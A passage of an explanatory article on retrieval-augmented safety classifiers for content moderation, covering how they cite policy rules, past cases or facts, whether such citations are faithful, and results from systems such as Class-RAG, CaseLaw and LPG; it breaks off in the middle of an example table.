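# Retrieval-augmented safety classification and source attribution: whether the cited source supports the label

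## What a safety label with a cited source claims

In retrieval-augmented classification, a system looks up passages or examples for each piece of content and uses them to help assign a label. In safety work, the label is usually "safe" or "unsafe", or a category of violation such as harassment. Some systems also cite a rule, past case or document as the basis for the label. A moderator handling an appeal or an auditor reviewing past removals can then compare the post with the cited source.

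Most of these classifiers are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions and follow written instructions. A guardrail model is a language model that labels the inputs or outputs of another model safe or unsafe. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) describes the usual kind as learning a fixed list of harms in training. A newer kind reads whatever policy the deploying organisation supplies. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) covers two released models that work this way. The model in *LPG* answers in the form "unsafe, policy n", which cites the policy only by number.

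In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted about 3,000 words in the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and over 26,000 in Meta's. A system can give the model the whole policy for every decision, or it can search for the passages that seem relevant to the post. The search commonly uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system picks the passages whose lists are closest to the post's. When a model then writes an answer with those passages in its input, this is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In retrieval-augmented classification, the model produces a label instead of an answer.

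### A quoted threat

Suppose rule 4.2 of a platform's policy forbids threats of violence, and rule 4.3 exempts quotation in news reporting. A local newspaper posts a story about abusive phone calls to a councillor, quoting one caller who told her "I will burn your house down". The platform's classifier searches the policy, labels the post unsafe and cites rule 4.2.

The label is wrong, because the newspaper threatened nobody and rule 4.3 covers this situation. The citation still looks plausible because the cited rule exists and concerns threats, and the post contains a threat.

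Real policies also have exceptions. Meta's *Violence and Incitement* policy prohibits threats of violence but lets people share them to raise awareness or condemn them. In May 2023 a Pakistani news outlet posted a video in which a politician spoke of hanging public officials. Meta's automated systems flagged the post 45 times over the following months, and two human reviewers disagreed about whether it broke the violence rule. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, ruled in *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024) that the post should stay up because a media outlet had shared the speech to inform others, so the awareness exception applied. When the outlet posted the video, though, that exception appeared only in Meta's internal guidance to reviewers. A classifier that searched the public policy would have found the prohibition but not the exception. *Shared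 Al Jazeera post* (2022) concerns a more straightforward mistake. Facebook removed a post that shared a news item about a threat from the military wing of Hamas, then reversed its decision, and the Board agreed with the reversal.

Philosophers of language would say the newspaper mentions the caller's words but does not use them. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested language models on hateful statements and on expert replies that repeated some of the hateful wording to rebut it. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, misclassified 20% of the replies as real uses of the hateful language (plus or minus about nine points). *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports the same confusion over quoted hate in widely used open-source detectors and in the commercial Perspective API. Those detectors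 are simpler than the newest language models, so the finding applies more to tools in common use than to the best available.

A classifier can look up more than rules. The source library, the stored collection that it searches, may hold three kinds of material, and a citation claims something different for each:

- A rule is one clause of a policy or law. Citing it claims that the post falls under the clause.
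- A precedent is a past case, stored with its facts and its label. Citing last year's post about a threat to a mayor claims that the two posts are alike where it matters.
- A fact about the world can settle whether a condition in a rule holds. Citing a press register to show that an account belongs to a newspaper claims that the entry is true and that the decision turns on it.

Majumdar and colleagues compare guidance by rules with guidance by precedents on posts from Bluesky. They liken rules to civil law, which relies on codes, and precedents to common law, which relies on earlier rulings. They leave external sources for fact-checking to future work.

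### Four questions about one citation

Anyone who checks the classifier's output on the newspaper's post has four things to ask:

1. Does the cited rule exist, and did the search return it?
2. Does the rule support the label?
3. Did the rule influence the label?
4. Is the label right?

A simple program can determine whether the cited rule exists and was retrieved by comparing its number with the list of retrieved rules. Rule 4.2 passes this check. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) observes that invented references are relatively easy to spot.

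Support means that the cited source, read together with the content, justifies the label. Researchers often call this citation correctness, which is a misleading name because a label can be wrong while its citation is "correct". Rule 4.2 seems to justify "unsafe" when compared with the quoted words alone. But rule 4.3 exempts news quotation from rule 4.2, so rule 4.2 does not support the label, and a checker who has only the cited rule and the post could easily miss that. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this relation between rules an override in *RuleSafe-VL*. They gave ten models policy statements and the separate rules inside them, and asked how the rules relate. The best model scored 64.8 out of 100 on Macro-F1, which averages across categories and penalises both misses and false alarms.

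Influence means that the source made a causal difference to the label or to the model's confidence in it. The classifier may have drawn on rule 4.2 when it labeled the newspaper's post "unsafe" and applied the rule too broadly, or it may have chosen the label because of the word "burn" and then cited the rule as the nearest fit. The output would be the same in both cases, so it does not show whether the rule had any influence.

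Whether the label is right depends on the whole policy, sensibly applied, and sensible people disagree about how to apply it. Majumdar and colleagues looked at posts on which two openly available models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, disagreed. Where Gemma labelled a post rude and Qwen labelled it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen more often cited the exceptions, as in the choice between rules 4.2 and 4.3. Two of the researchers then separately judged which decision was better and which model had better policy support for its own decision. On these rude-or-safe posts, they agreed about the support in 60% of cases and about the decision in only 40%. Both judgements are difficult, and one can be harder than the other on the same post.

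The label can be wrong, the cited source can fail to support it, or the source can have had no influence on it, and any one of these can happen without the other two. In every case below, the cited source exists and the search returned it.

| Case | Supports the label? | Influenced the label? | Label right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man messages the councillor: "I will burn your house down." The classifier labels the message unsafe and cites rule 5.1, which forbids publishing home addresses. Without rule 5.1 in its input it would have answered "safe". | No | Yes | Yes |
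| The same message. The classifier labels it unsafe and cites rule 4.2. It would have given the same label, with the same confidence, had rule 4.2 never existed. | Yes | No | Yes |
| The newspaper's post. The classifier looks up the account in a press register, finds an entry saying that the paper has closed, and cites the entry as its reason for refusing the news exemption. The entry is out of date. | Yes | Yes | No |

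The out-of-date register has a counterpart in question answering. Wallat and colleagues point out that a wrong answer can carry a correct citation if the cited document contains false information. Checking the citation more carefully would not catch this error, so somebody has to check the accuracy of the documents in the collection.

### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat and colleagues combine existence, support and influence into one definition. Let *s* be a statement that a model has generated, and let *A* be the set of documents that it retrieved as context. Citing a document *a* for *s* is faithful if

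- *a* belongs to *A*,
- *a* supports *s*, and
- *a* had a causal impact on *s*.

They wrote this definition for question answering. For a classifier, *s* is the label and *a* is the cited rule, precedent or fact. The definition does not require *s* to be true, so the citation to the out-of-date register counts as faithful. The citation of rule 4.2 for the newspaper's post does not, however the classifier reached the label, because the rule does not support it. Some earlier papers use "faithfulness" to mean support alone, and the definition was meant to clear up that confusion.

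Post-rationalization occurs when a model reaches an answer without a source and then cites one that seems to fit. Wallat and colleagues give the example of asking for the capital of Germany. A model may write "Berlin" from its training and then cite a retrieved document that happens to agree, or it may take the answer from the document. The sentence and the citation are identical in both cases, so a reader can't tell from them which one happened. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe a post-rationalized citation that agrees with the answer as both correct and unfaithful. A cruder post-rationalization would cite a document about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin". A reader can catch that one because the document also fails to support the answer.

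Some evidence from a model's internals suggests that answering and citing can be separate processes. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) swapped internal signals between runs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, to find which parts of the model drive its decision to add a citation. That decision depended heavily on a shallow cue, whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document. The model's internal representation of its own answer was not among the strongest drivers. The experiment covered only one small model and single-fact questions, so it is unclear how often larger models, or classifiers, behave the same way.

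Since causal impact is hard to observe, Wallat and colleagues derive two conditions that any faithful citation must meet:

- If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either generate a different statement or reach the same statement by another route, from other evidence or from its memory.
- If someone adds irrelevant documents, the citation should stay where it was, provided that the answer has not changed.

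In the example of the man who messaged the councillor, the platform might narrow rule 4.2 to cover only threats against children. If the citation of rule 4.2 was faithful, the label should then change to "safe" or rest on something other than rule 4.2. If the rule stays the same but the retrieved passages also include a clause about the sale of pets, a faithful citation should not change. Wallat and colleagues tested this condition about irrelevant documents on a question-answering model, which often failed it.

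Both conditions are necessary, but a classifier can meet them and still cite unfaithfully. If the label stays the same when the retrieved information is altered, the rule may never have mattered, or the model may have fallen back on another reason, and the label alone does not show which. A classifier that has only two labels, and several reasons that would each produce "unsafe", can more easily pass while citing unfaithfully than a system that writes whole sentences.

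### Sound reasons that were not the cause

A post-rationalized citation, one found after the classifier has chosen its label, is good enough for some purposes. Whether rule 4.2 justifies removing the man's message depends on the message, the rule and the rest of the policy, not on when the classifier found the rule. If he appeals, the moderator has to decide whether he made a threat. He did, and it is no defence that the classifier reacted to the word "burn". Similarly, a judge may make up her mind in the first five minutes and still write a judgment that holds up on appeal.

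An overseer also wants to know what the classifier will do next. Suppose the platform adds an exemption to rule 4.2 for lines quoted from films. If the classifier was applying the rule, it should now label posts with film quotations safe. If it was reacting to certain words, those posts will still be removed, each with a citation to a rule that no longer covers them. *SingGuard* (2026) describes how guardrail models that learn from fixed labels often pick up a shortcut from surface patterns to the label, and notes that giving such a model a new policy does not guarantee that its judgements will follow it.

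Li and colleagues measured how often a model's label changes when the rule behind it is removed. They took content that was unsafe under a supplied policy and deleted only the rule or rules it violated, so that the correct label became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned in writing first. DynaGuard-8B, a guardrail model built to read supplied policies, switched in only 36%. In the remaining cases, the models kept the "unsafe" label even though the rule that an accurate citation would have named was gone. All of these models are small, and the test was used to argue for a rival system, but the specialised guardrail did so much worse than the general-purpose model that this is reason enough not to infer from a well-formed citation that the cited rule influenced the label.

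Adding a rule can fail in the same way as deleting one. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) collects examples in which the models' criterion counted content as unsafe only if it gave actionable steps. Some models still blocked requests that merely mentioned a harmful procedure, which the paper attributes to broad safety heuristics. Because the examples were hand-picked, they don't show how often this happens.

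An engineer who knows the cause also knows what to repair. If the classifier flagged the newspaper's post because it applied rule 4.2 without rule 4.3, ensuring that the search returns both rules may be enough. If it flagged the post because of the word "burn", the newspaper's next story will be removed too, even if every input includes rule 4.3.

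## Choosing what to retrieve: rules, past cases or facts

Before the newspaper's post arrives, engineers decide how to split the policy into entries, which text to turn into embeddings, and how many entries to pass to the model. These decisions determine whether a search returns rule 4.3 along with rule 4.2. Engineers make the same decisions for a library of past cases.

*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system built at Meta to screen the prompts that people send to generative AI. The system retrieves past cases, not rules. Its library holds 7,050 short prompts with their labels. For each new prompt, it retrieves four of these examples and passes them to a classifier, a version of the language model Llama-3-8B that the team trained further for this task.

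### Writing the library entries

In a library of rules, the main choice is how much text to put in each entry. A whole chapter on violence makes a poor entry because its embedding blends threats, weapons and gore, so it matches many posts, but only loosely. Single clauses give closer matches but separate rules from their exceptions. For example, the newspaper's post repeats the caller's words about burning a house down. Its embedding will probably be close to a ban on threats and farther from a clause on news reporting that doesn't mention violence, so a search for the closest clause may well return rule 4.2 alone.

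Storing a rule and its exceptions as one entry ensures that the search retrieves them together. This works if each exception belongs to one rule, but many exceptions apply to several. Bluesky's guidelines, which Majumdar and colleagues reproduce, protect journalism, education and survivors' stories in a separate section at the end, far from the rules on violence and self-harm. Copying that section into every entry would make the entries' embeddings more similar and the rules harder to distinguish in a search. Embedding each rule by itself and storing a link to its exceptions is probably better, with the system adding the exceptions to the prompt whenever the search finds the rule.

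Definitions can be split in the same way. In *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums*, Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2023) collected eleven definitions of hate speech from Canadian criminal law, human rights codes and the policies of five social media platforms. Each definition describes the forbidden conduct and lists the protected groups. The descriptions are much alike, and most of the definitions differ mainly in their lists, a few of which include veterans or people with a serious disease. If a program cuts the document between the description and the list, the search can return a ban on attacking protected groups without the list needed to tell whether veterans are protected.

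Chen and colleagues built their library of precedents from CoPro, a public collection of prompts sorted by concept. For each concept, a program grouped the safe prompts into seven clusters of similar texts and kept the most central prompt from each, then did the same with the unsafe prompts. This produced 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe examples. The method keeps the library small, balanced and fairly free of duplicates, but it favours typical prompts, even though precedents would help most with borderline ones.

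A larger model, Llama-3-70B, then wrote a short explanation for each label. It seems nobody checked them all, because one entry printed in the paper has "fail to query metagen", evidently an error message, instead of an explanation.

Duplicates do the most damage where past cases decide the label directly. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu in which similar past cases vote on the label. If the library holds many near-identical cases with the same labelling mistake, they can outvote the other cases. Cases with a label that is more common in the library can also outvote the rest, so *CaseLaw* advises keeping the number of cases per label roughly equal.

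### Finding the nearest entries

The system computes the entries' embeddings in advance, so only the new post still needs one when it arrives. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a post with embedding *x* and an entry with embedding *c*, it is

cos(*x*, *c*) = (*x* · *c*) / (‖*x*‖ ‖*c*‖)

*x* · *c* is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and ‖*x*‖ is the length of *x* drawn as an arrow. Cosine similarity is 1 when the two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Class-RAG instead uses the straight-line distance between the two points.

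The choice of text to embed matters a great deal. Lu and colleagues compared three options on 2,000 Xiaohongshu posts, half of them safe, from a category of content that sets men and women against each other. The table gives precision, the share of flagged posts that are unsafe, and recall, the share of unsafe posts that the system flags.

| Text that the system embeds | Precision on unsafe posts | Recall on unsafe posts |
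|---|---|---|
| The post as written | 67.4% | 64.6% |
| A summary by a language model | 74.0% | 72.5% |
| A structured record | 87.7% | 85.2% |

The structured record keeps suspicious phrases word for word and adds the post's main claim, topic, subtopic and type of expression. A summary tends to drop the words that make a post hostile, and those words are easy to miss in the full text. Recording the type of expression might also help with the newspaper's post by marking the threat as a quotation. The company ran this evaluation on its own system, and it first had to train a model on 100,000 annotated posts to write such records.

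Designers also choose how many entries to retrieve and whether to balance safe and unsafe ones. Class-RAG retrieves the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones, so the classifier always gets both kinds. Without this rule, a harmless prompt on a touchy subject might retrieve four unsafe examples. But the rule also retrieves two unsafe examples for prompts that resemble nothing unsafe. One test prompt printed in the paper describes a clock tower behind a building, with stray spaces inserted to disguise the words. None of the four examples retrieved for it helps classify it. The two unsafe ones describe a mischievous old man and an "old fart" with a cane, and the two safe ones describe a dancer at a festival and a giggling child.

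A minimum similarity keeps out such distant neighbours. CaseLaw sets a separate minimum for every stored case, and a higher one where the case's hostility is only implied, because such a case can easily resemble harmless posts. It then decides as follows:

1. Find the 16 nearest cases.
2. Drop every case whose similarity to the post falls short of its own minimum.
3. Let each remaining case cast one vote for its label, and choose the label with the most votes. Average similarity breaks a tie.
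4. If no case remains, send the post to a human reviewer.

Lu and colleagues found that recall on unsafe posts rose from 73% with 4 cases to 82% with 16, but only to 84% with 24.

Most systems put the retrieved entries into a language model's prompt with the post and the instructions, and the model classifies the post. Some first rerank the entries with a second model that reads the post together with each candidate. This is slower than comparing stored embeddings, so it suits a shortlist. In Class-RAG, each example comes with its label and explanation, and the model learns to write its own label before naming the example it relied on. Each extra entry makes the prompt longer and increases the compute needed for the decision.

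### What Class-RAG gained from its examples

Class-RAG estimates the probability that a prompt is unsafe, and the operator picks the threshold above which to block it. A lower threshold catches more unsafe prompts but usually blocks more harmless ones too. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds.

Suppose a classifier ranks four prompts from most to least suspicious, and their true labels, in that order, are unsafe, safe, unsafe, safe. A threshold that catches only the first unsafe prompt has a precision of 1. A threshold that catches both must also flag the safe prompt between them, so its precision is 2/3. The area under the precision-recall curve, calculated in the usual stepwise way, is the average of these two precisions, about 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores roughly the share of unsafe prompts in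 the test set.

On ordinary CoPro test prompts, Class-RAG and the same Llama model trained without retrieval both scored 1.000. Chen and colleagues therefore disguised the prompts in eight ways, for example with typos, merged words or lookalike characters. Averaged over the plain and disguised versions, Class-RAG scored 0.938 and the model without retrieval 0.908, so retrieval made the classifier somewhat more robust. Retrieval hardly helped on test data from outside the training distribution, where the averages were 0.920 and 0.915 and the model without retrieval did better on merged words and on split words.

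The larger gain came from adding examples. With its original library, Class-RAG scored 0.229 on I2P++, an outside test set that combines unsafe prompts for image generators with harmless photo captions. Adding 1,691 examples from the validation portions of I2P++ and another outside set raised the score to 0.791 without retraining. A platform that discovers a new kind of abuse could add examples of it within hours, whereas retraining takes days or weeks.

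However, the added examples came from the same collections as the test prompts, so they matched those prompts about as closely as a library's examples can. The unsafe prompts and safe captions in I2P++ also come from different sources, so part of the gain may reflect a difference in style between the two.

Unsuitable examples lowered Class-RAG's scores. On I2P++, it scored 0.377 with no examples and 0.229 with examples from the original library. On the other outside set, it scored 0.959 without examples and 0.917 with them. A system that always retrieves four examples can therefore do worse than one that retrieves none, which is a good reason to require a minimum similarity.

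Once the library matched the test, more examples improved the score. The average score across the plain and disguised versions of I2P++ rose from 0.501 with 212 added examples to 0.677 with all 1,691. With the full library, showing the model eight examples instead of four raised the average to 0.721.

### Retrieving policy text to detect hate speech

In *Classification is a RAG problem*, Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025) test a system that retrieves rules. The system, called the Contextual Policy Engine, is a product of their employer, Contextual AI. In-house experts wrote a detailed hate-speech policy with definitions, explanations and edge cases. The system splits the policy into passages, finds candidates with embeddings, reranks them and gives the best to a language model. The model must then decide whether the post breaks this policy, which may differ from the notion of hate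 speech it learned in training. It returns a label, a category such as dehumanization, the group under attack and a written explanation.

The first test used HateCheck, a public set of 3,728 short sentences, mostly generated from templates. The system labelled 98.4% correctly, compared with 99.4% for OpenAI's moderation service when the team counted only its hate categories. The exact figure is uncertain because the published hits and misses add up to 2,700 hateful sentences, but the test set contains only 2,563.

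The team then added Trump voters, furries (fans of animal characters with human traits) and homeless people to the policy's protected groups, and wrote 460 test sentences about each of the three. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, fell slightly, from 0.988 on the original sentences to 0.972 on the new ones. Llama Guard 3, a guardrail model from Meta, scored 0.420 when restricted to its hate category. But the team did not give Llama Guard the expanded list of protected groups, so its low score mostly reflects a different definition of hate speech.

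The most informative test took one of the three groups back out of the policy. The system then correctly labelled between 97% and 99% of the sentences about that group as non-hateful, including attacks it previously had to flag, so the policy text clearly affected its labels. The edits also reduced detection of attacks on Trump voters, who were still on the list. The system caught 94% of these attacks when all three groups were protected, but 86% when the team exempted furries and 85% when it exempted homeless people. Willats and colleagues suspect that overlapping definitions or terms in the policy caused the drop. Editing one rule is therefore a reason to re-test the neighbouring ones.

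They call the system "inherently explainable" because it can show the user the passages it retrieved. Those passages were in the model's input, but that doesn't establish that the written explanation gives the right rule or the reason for the label on a particular post. They leave the evaluation of explanations to future work. They also acknowledge that the search may miss the relevant section of a long policy and can't make up for a gap in the policy itself.

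### Written rules or past cases

Rules are compact, and an editor can alter thousands of decisions by changing one sentence. They are also hard to write well. *Case Law Grounding* (2023), which proposes using precedents to align decisions by people and AI, observes that detailed rules often require trained moderators to apply them consistently, which many smaller organisations cannot afford. Incomplete or conflicting rules can also produce decisions that a community never intended. A community without a thorough policy may still have years of recorded decisions.

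Majumdar and colleagues compared policy rules with past cases on 1,000 randomly chosen Bluesky posts. In one arm, models read the full policy, including detailed rules that the team partly reconstructed from the documentation of Bluesky's moderation tools. In the other, they read short definitions of the labels and past posts labeled by Bluesky. The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reached an F1 of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with the examples. Bluesky's deployed system scored 0.22. Only 27 of the 1,000 posts were unsafe, so small differences between the models mean little.

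This near-tie is weak evidence about retrieval, because neither arm retrieved anything for the individual post. The team put the whole policy in the prompt, and the examples behind the 0.59 were "prototypical" ones, meaning the same ten most typical posts for each label were used for every decision. The team also tried retrieving the ten most similar past posts for each label, and this did worst. Across ten models, the false alarm rate was 28.7% with retrieved examples, 17.2% with random ones and 13.6% with prototypical ones. False alarms for rudeness rose from 523 with prototypical examples to 1,247 with retrieved ones.

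The team suspects that the models matched superficial words and images. This seems plausible, because a harmless post containing a swear word would retrieve the ten rude posts most like it, which might share little with it beyond the swear word. The examples also included Bluesky's labelling mistakes. When the researchers reviewed 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, they judged about 16% safe.

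Retrieved precedents worked better in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026), which tested Jev and Laya, two models that take instructions and examples but return only a choice and a probability. Each model had to choose the rule that a comment broke or choose "none". The table shows how often each model was exactly right with the complete list of rules alone, and with that list plus the five most similar past cases.

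| Test | Jev: rules only | Jev: rules and cases | Laya: rules only | Laya: rules and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| A wider set of Reddit communities | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's 41 hate-speech rules | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Precedents helped Jev every time, while Laya gained less and once got slightly worse. Showing the cases without the rules sometimes gave even higher scores, such as 72.5% for Jev in the six large communities. But the model could then choose only among the rules that appeared in the retrieved cases, which made the task easier. In the wider set of communities, Jev scored 58.3% this way, where always answering "no rule broken" would have scored 50%, and it named the right rule for only 26.5% of the violations.

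Similar precedents also raised Jev's accuracy on an adapted version of the Bluesky posts, from 84.0% to 86.7%, even though such precedents had hurt the models that Majumdar and colleagues tested. Differences between the two set-ups could explain this. Mazzoni and Failla retrieved the five most similar posts whatever their label, so a harmless post could bring back mostly harmless ones. Their precedents carried the researchers' labels instead of Bluesky's. They also drew the precedents from the test collection itself, which mixes random posts with posts that Bluesky had flagged and posts from reputable organisations. The precedents may therefore have revealed which group a post came from, which alone is a strong clue to its label.

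This evidence does not clearly favor either rules or precedents. For a policy of about 3,000 words like Bluesky's, supplying the full text is the safer starting point because it avoids retrieval errors and takes less compute. Gemma 4 handled about 49 posts a minute with the full policy and about 10 with examples, which included many images. Precedents are worth adding when their labels are reliable and they can include similar safe cases.

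The model must also be able to use the policy. When Majumdar and colleagues gave Llama Guard 4 Bluesky's policy in place of its own list of harms, it scored an F1 of only 0.24 on the random posts. Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model they used as its counterpart, reached 0.44 with the same policy.

### Looking up facts

Some posts can't be understood without outside knowledge. Neo-Nazis use the number 88 as code for "Heil Hitler", because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. A rule against praising Hitler doesn't mention the number, and past cases help only if one involving the code is already stored. Retrieving the entry for 88 from a glossary of extremist codes would give the classifier the fact it needs to apply the rule.

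The number 88 is also a year of birth and a jersey number, so the glossary entry should list the innocent meanings and the signs that distinguish them. It also needs a date, because codes change. Citing the glossary can establish what the number may mean, but the classifier still has to work out what this author meant by it and find a rule that forbids that use. Class-RAG, CaseLaw and the Contextual Policy Engine don't look up facts of this kind, so their results don't measure how well such lookups work.

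### How retrieval fails

A missing exception is hard to see in a single decision, because the cited rule is real and on topic. It is easier to see across many decisions, for example when newsrooms repeatedly win appeals. An engineer can check for it by collecting posts that the exception covers and counting how often the search returns the exception. If the search returns rule 4.3 for 60 of 100 news quotations, the classifier decided the other 40 without it. If the search returned rule 4.3 and the label is still wrong, the error is in the model's reading. The count won't reveal an exception that nobody put in the library, like the awareness exception that Meta kept in its internal guidance.

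A search can also miss a rule because people who break it don't use its vocabulary. In *HateModerate*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked students to find examples for each of Facebook's 41 hate-speech rules. The student assigned the rule on victims of hate crimes found few at first, because posts rarely contain the words "hate crime". He found more once he searched for "lynching" and "holocaust". Embeddings can reduce this problem because they compare meanings as well as words, but adding concrete examples to the rule's entry makes a match more likely. If the search misses the right rule, the classifier may cite a broader or related rule, or label the post safe.

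When a policy changes, outdated library entries cause errors from that date on. Lu and colleagues simulated a policy change by adding four exemptions, which altered the correct label for 10,000 of their 50,000 posts. The average precision of a language model that kept retrieving cases with the old labels fell from about 65% to about 54%. CaseLaw, whose library received the new labels, fell from 84.6% to 82.9%. CaseLaw needs no retraining after such a change, but somebody still has to find and relabel the affected cases.

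A version number and an effective date on each entry in a rule library let a reviewer spot an outdated clause at once. Outdated precedents are harder to spot because their facts and labels stay the same after the underlying rule changes. If the platform stored the rule version with each case, it could find every case that an amendment might affect.

A retrieved case can also match the post's topic but differ in the respect that matters. For the newspaper's story, the nearest precedent might be last year's threat to a mayor, which has almost the same words and is labeled "unsafe". The two differ in who is making the threat, and an embedding of the full text may barely reflect this difference. Zheng and colleagues had a similar problem when they used embeddings to find harmless sentences for the rule against comparing people to objects. One of the top results was "Some men are sexist", which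 contains no such comparison. A reviewer can usually spot this kind of mismatch by reading the post and the cited case side by side.

Reading only the cited case can mislead a reviewer when similar cases in the library have conflicting labels. Chen and colleagues give a training example whose prompt describes a surgeon guiding a scalpel through delicate tissue. The search returned four descriptions of surgery, all very similar to the prompt and to one another. Two were labeled "safe" and two "unsafe", one supposedly because surgery might encourage self-harm and the other because the text might seem to glorify violence. The answer in the training example was "unsafe" and cited one of the unsafe cases. A reviewer who compared the prompt with that case would find an excellent match, but would have to check the uncited results to see that the safe cases matched almost as well.

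## Producing the label and the citation

In the training example about the surgeon, the answer gives the label "unsafe" before the cited case. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it computes each token from the input and the tokens it has already written. A citation written after the label therefore can't have influenced the label.

Designers have several other options. The model can reason to a rule before it writes the label. A separate program can search for a source once the label exists. The system can take the label from a vote among past cases, with no language model in the final step. An engineer can measure each source's effect by removing it and rerunning the classifier.

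### The label before the citation

Chen and colleagues trained Class-RAG to write "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token, then a citation such as "Unsafe Example 1", then a short explanation. Models that reason in writing usually put the reasoning first, but the team reversed the order to save time. In use, the classifier stops after the first token, and the system reads the probability the model assigned to "unsafe". The model writes a citation only if the operator lets it continue past that token.

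A citation produced after the label can't have affected it. The four retrieved examples may well have, because they were in the input from the start. When Chen and colleagues swapped the labels of all the library's examples and deleted the explanations, the classifier gave an unsafe label to almost every harmless prompt it had previously labeled safe, though it still labeled most unsafe prompts unsafe. This shows that the examples can affect the label, but not which of the four affected it for a given prompt.

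A citation written after the label may still be faithful, because the internal signals that made one example decisive could also lead the model to cite that example.

However, Class-RAG's training data give little reason to expect this. To produce the model answers, the team gave Llama-3-70B the prompt, the four examples and the correct label, and asked it to cite one or more examples and explain the hint those examples gave. Llama-3-70B always had the label before it picked an example, so Class-RAG learned to imitate post-rationalized citations. Chen and colleagues scored only the labels, so their results don't show how often the cited example influenced the label.

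### Reasons before the label

If the model writes its reasons first, it reads them when it writes the label, so they can influence it. Li and colleagues built their guardrail model, LPG, around a reasoning trace with three stages. For the man who messaged the councillor, it might go like this:

1. **Intent analysis.** The model works out what the writer wants, including aims hidden behind role-play or hypothetical questions. Here, the man wants to frighten the councillor.
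2. **Policy analysis.** The model picks out the few rules that might apply and judges each one. Rule 4.2 forbids threats and the message is a threat. Rule 4.3 doesn't help him, because he isn't quoting anyone.
3. **Verdict.** The model writes "safe" or a string such as "unsafe, policy n", with several numbers if the content breaks several rules.

There is some evidence that written reasoning affects labels. Li and colleagues ran several models 15 times on the same two sets of 100 items, with some randomness in the choice of each token. When Qwen3-4B answered directly, the standard deviation of its accuracy across runs was at most 0.05 percentage points. For the version that reasons in writing, it was 2.2 points on one set and 2.7 on the other. Li and colleagues explain that any change in the wording of a long chain of reasoning may change the final label. This is awkward because the same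 post can be labelled safe on one run and unsafe on the next.

It also doesn't show that the named rule made the difference, because the written policy analysis may itself be a post-rationalization. Wallat and colleagues cite earlier work in which some models relied heavily on their written reasoning and others produced it after the fact. Training can tie the reasons more closely to the label, but LPG's training texts have the same weakness as Class-RAG's. The team gave a larger model, Qwen3-32B, the correct verdict and the violated rules and had it write traces justifying them, so that the reasons would never contradict the label.

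The deployed version of LPG replaces the text of the first two stages with ten "latent tokens", four for intent and six for policy analysis. These are lists of numbers that the model passes from one step to the next without turning them into words. During training, the model also had to reconstruct short summaries of the larger model's reasoning from these lists, which makes the lists more likely to carry the same content. Before deployment, the team removes the components that feed this reconstruction.

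An auditor therefore sees only the verdict, such as "unsafe, policy 4.2", in which the label again comes before the rule. The model may have selected rule 4.2 in its hidden steps before writing "unsafe", but nobody can read those steps to check.

The hidden steps, or latent tokens, improve LPG's labels. Li and colleagues tested them on an altered version of DynaBench, a test set whose items come with about 14 rules on average. Accuracy was 68.1% without latent tokens and 72.2% with ten. Written reasoning reached about 73.1% and, unlike LPG, produced a readable trace, but it took nearly five times as long.

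The results don't show whether the policy number is right. On another test set, GuardSet-X, LPG labelled 96.9% of items correctly and the best rival 81.7%, but these scores measure only whether the "safe" or "unsafe" label is correct. Exactly one rule determines each GuardSet-X item's label, so the set would also suit testing the policy numbers.

### A source found after the decision

Some question-answering systems write an answer first and then search for documents that support it. Others retrieve documents, answer with those documents in the input, and then run a second, independent search for something to cite. Wallat and colleagues call the citations from both kinds "unfaithful to the model by design", because the search for citations does not depend on how the model reached its answer.

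A platform could do the same with an older classifier that only returns a category such as "violence". A separate program would search the policy for the clause closest to the flagged post and attach it to the decision. For the man's message it would probably find rule 4.2, which supports the label. But rule 4.2 was not in the classifier's input. The rule may have indirectly influenced the label by guiding the moderators who labelled the training data, but changing the rule today would not change the label. Where the model did have the policy in its input, the second search may happen to find the clause that affected the label.

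This arrangement is still useful because it works with any classifier and can give a moderator a starting point for an appeal. If the search finds no rule against a post that the classifier labelled unsafe, that is a good reason to send the post to a human reviewer.

The main danger is that a program looking for a rule to fit the label "unsafe" will favour prohibitions and tend to overlook exemptions such as rule 4.3. A separate search for exemptions would reduce this problem, provided that somebody acts on the results.

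### Letting precedents vote

CaseLaw, the Xiaohongshu system, uses no language model after retrieval. Each retrieved case that reaches its own similarity threshold counts as one vote, and mean similarity breaks a tie. If two labels are still tied, Lu and colleagues send the post to a human reviewer.

Here is an invented example with five retrieved cases:

| Case | Similarity | Threshold | Label | Can it vote? |
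|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.88 | Unsafe | Yes |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.85 | Safe | Yes |
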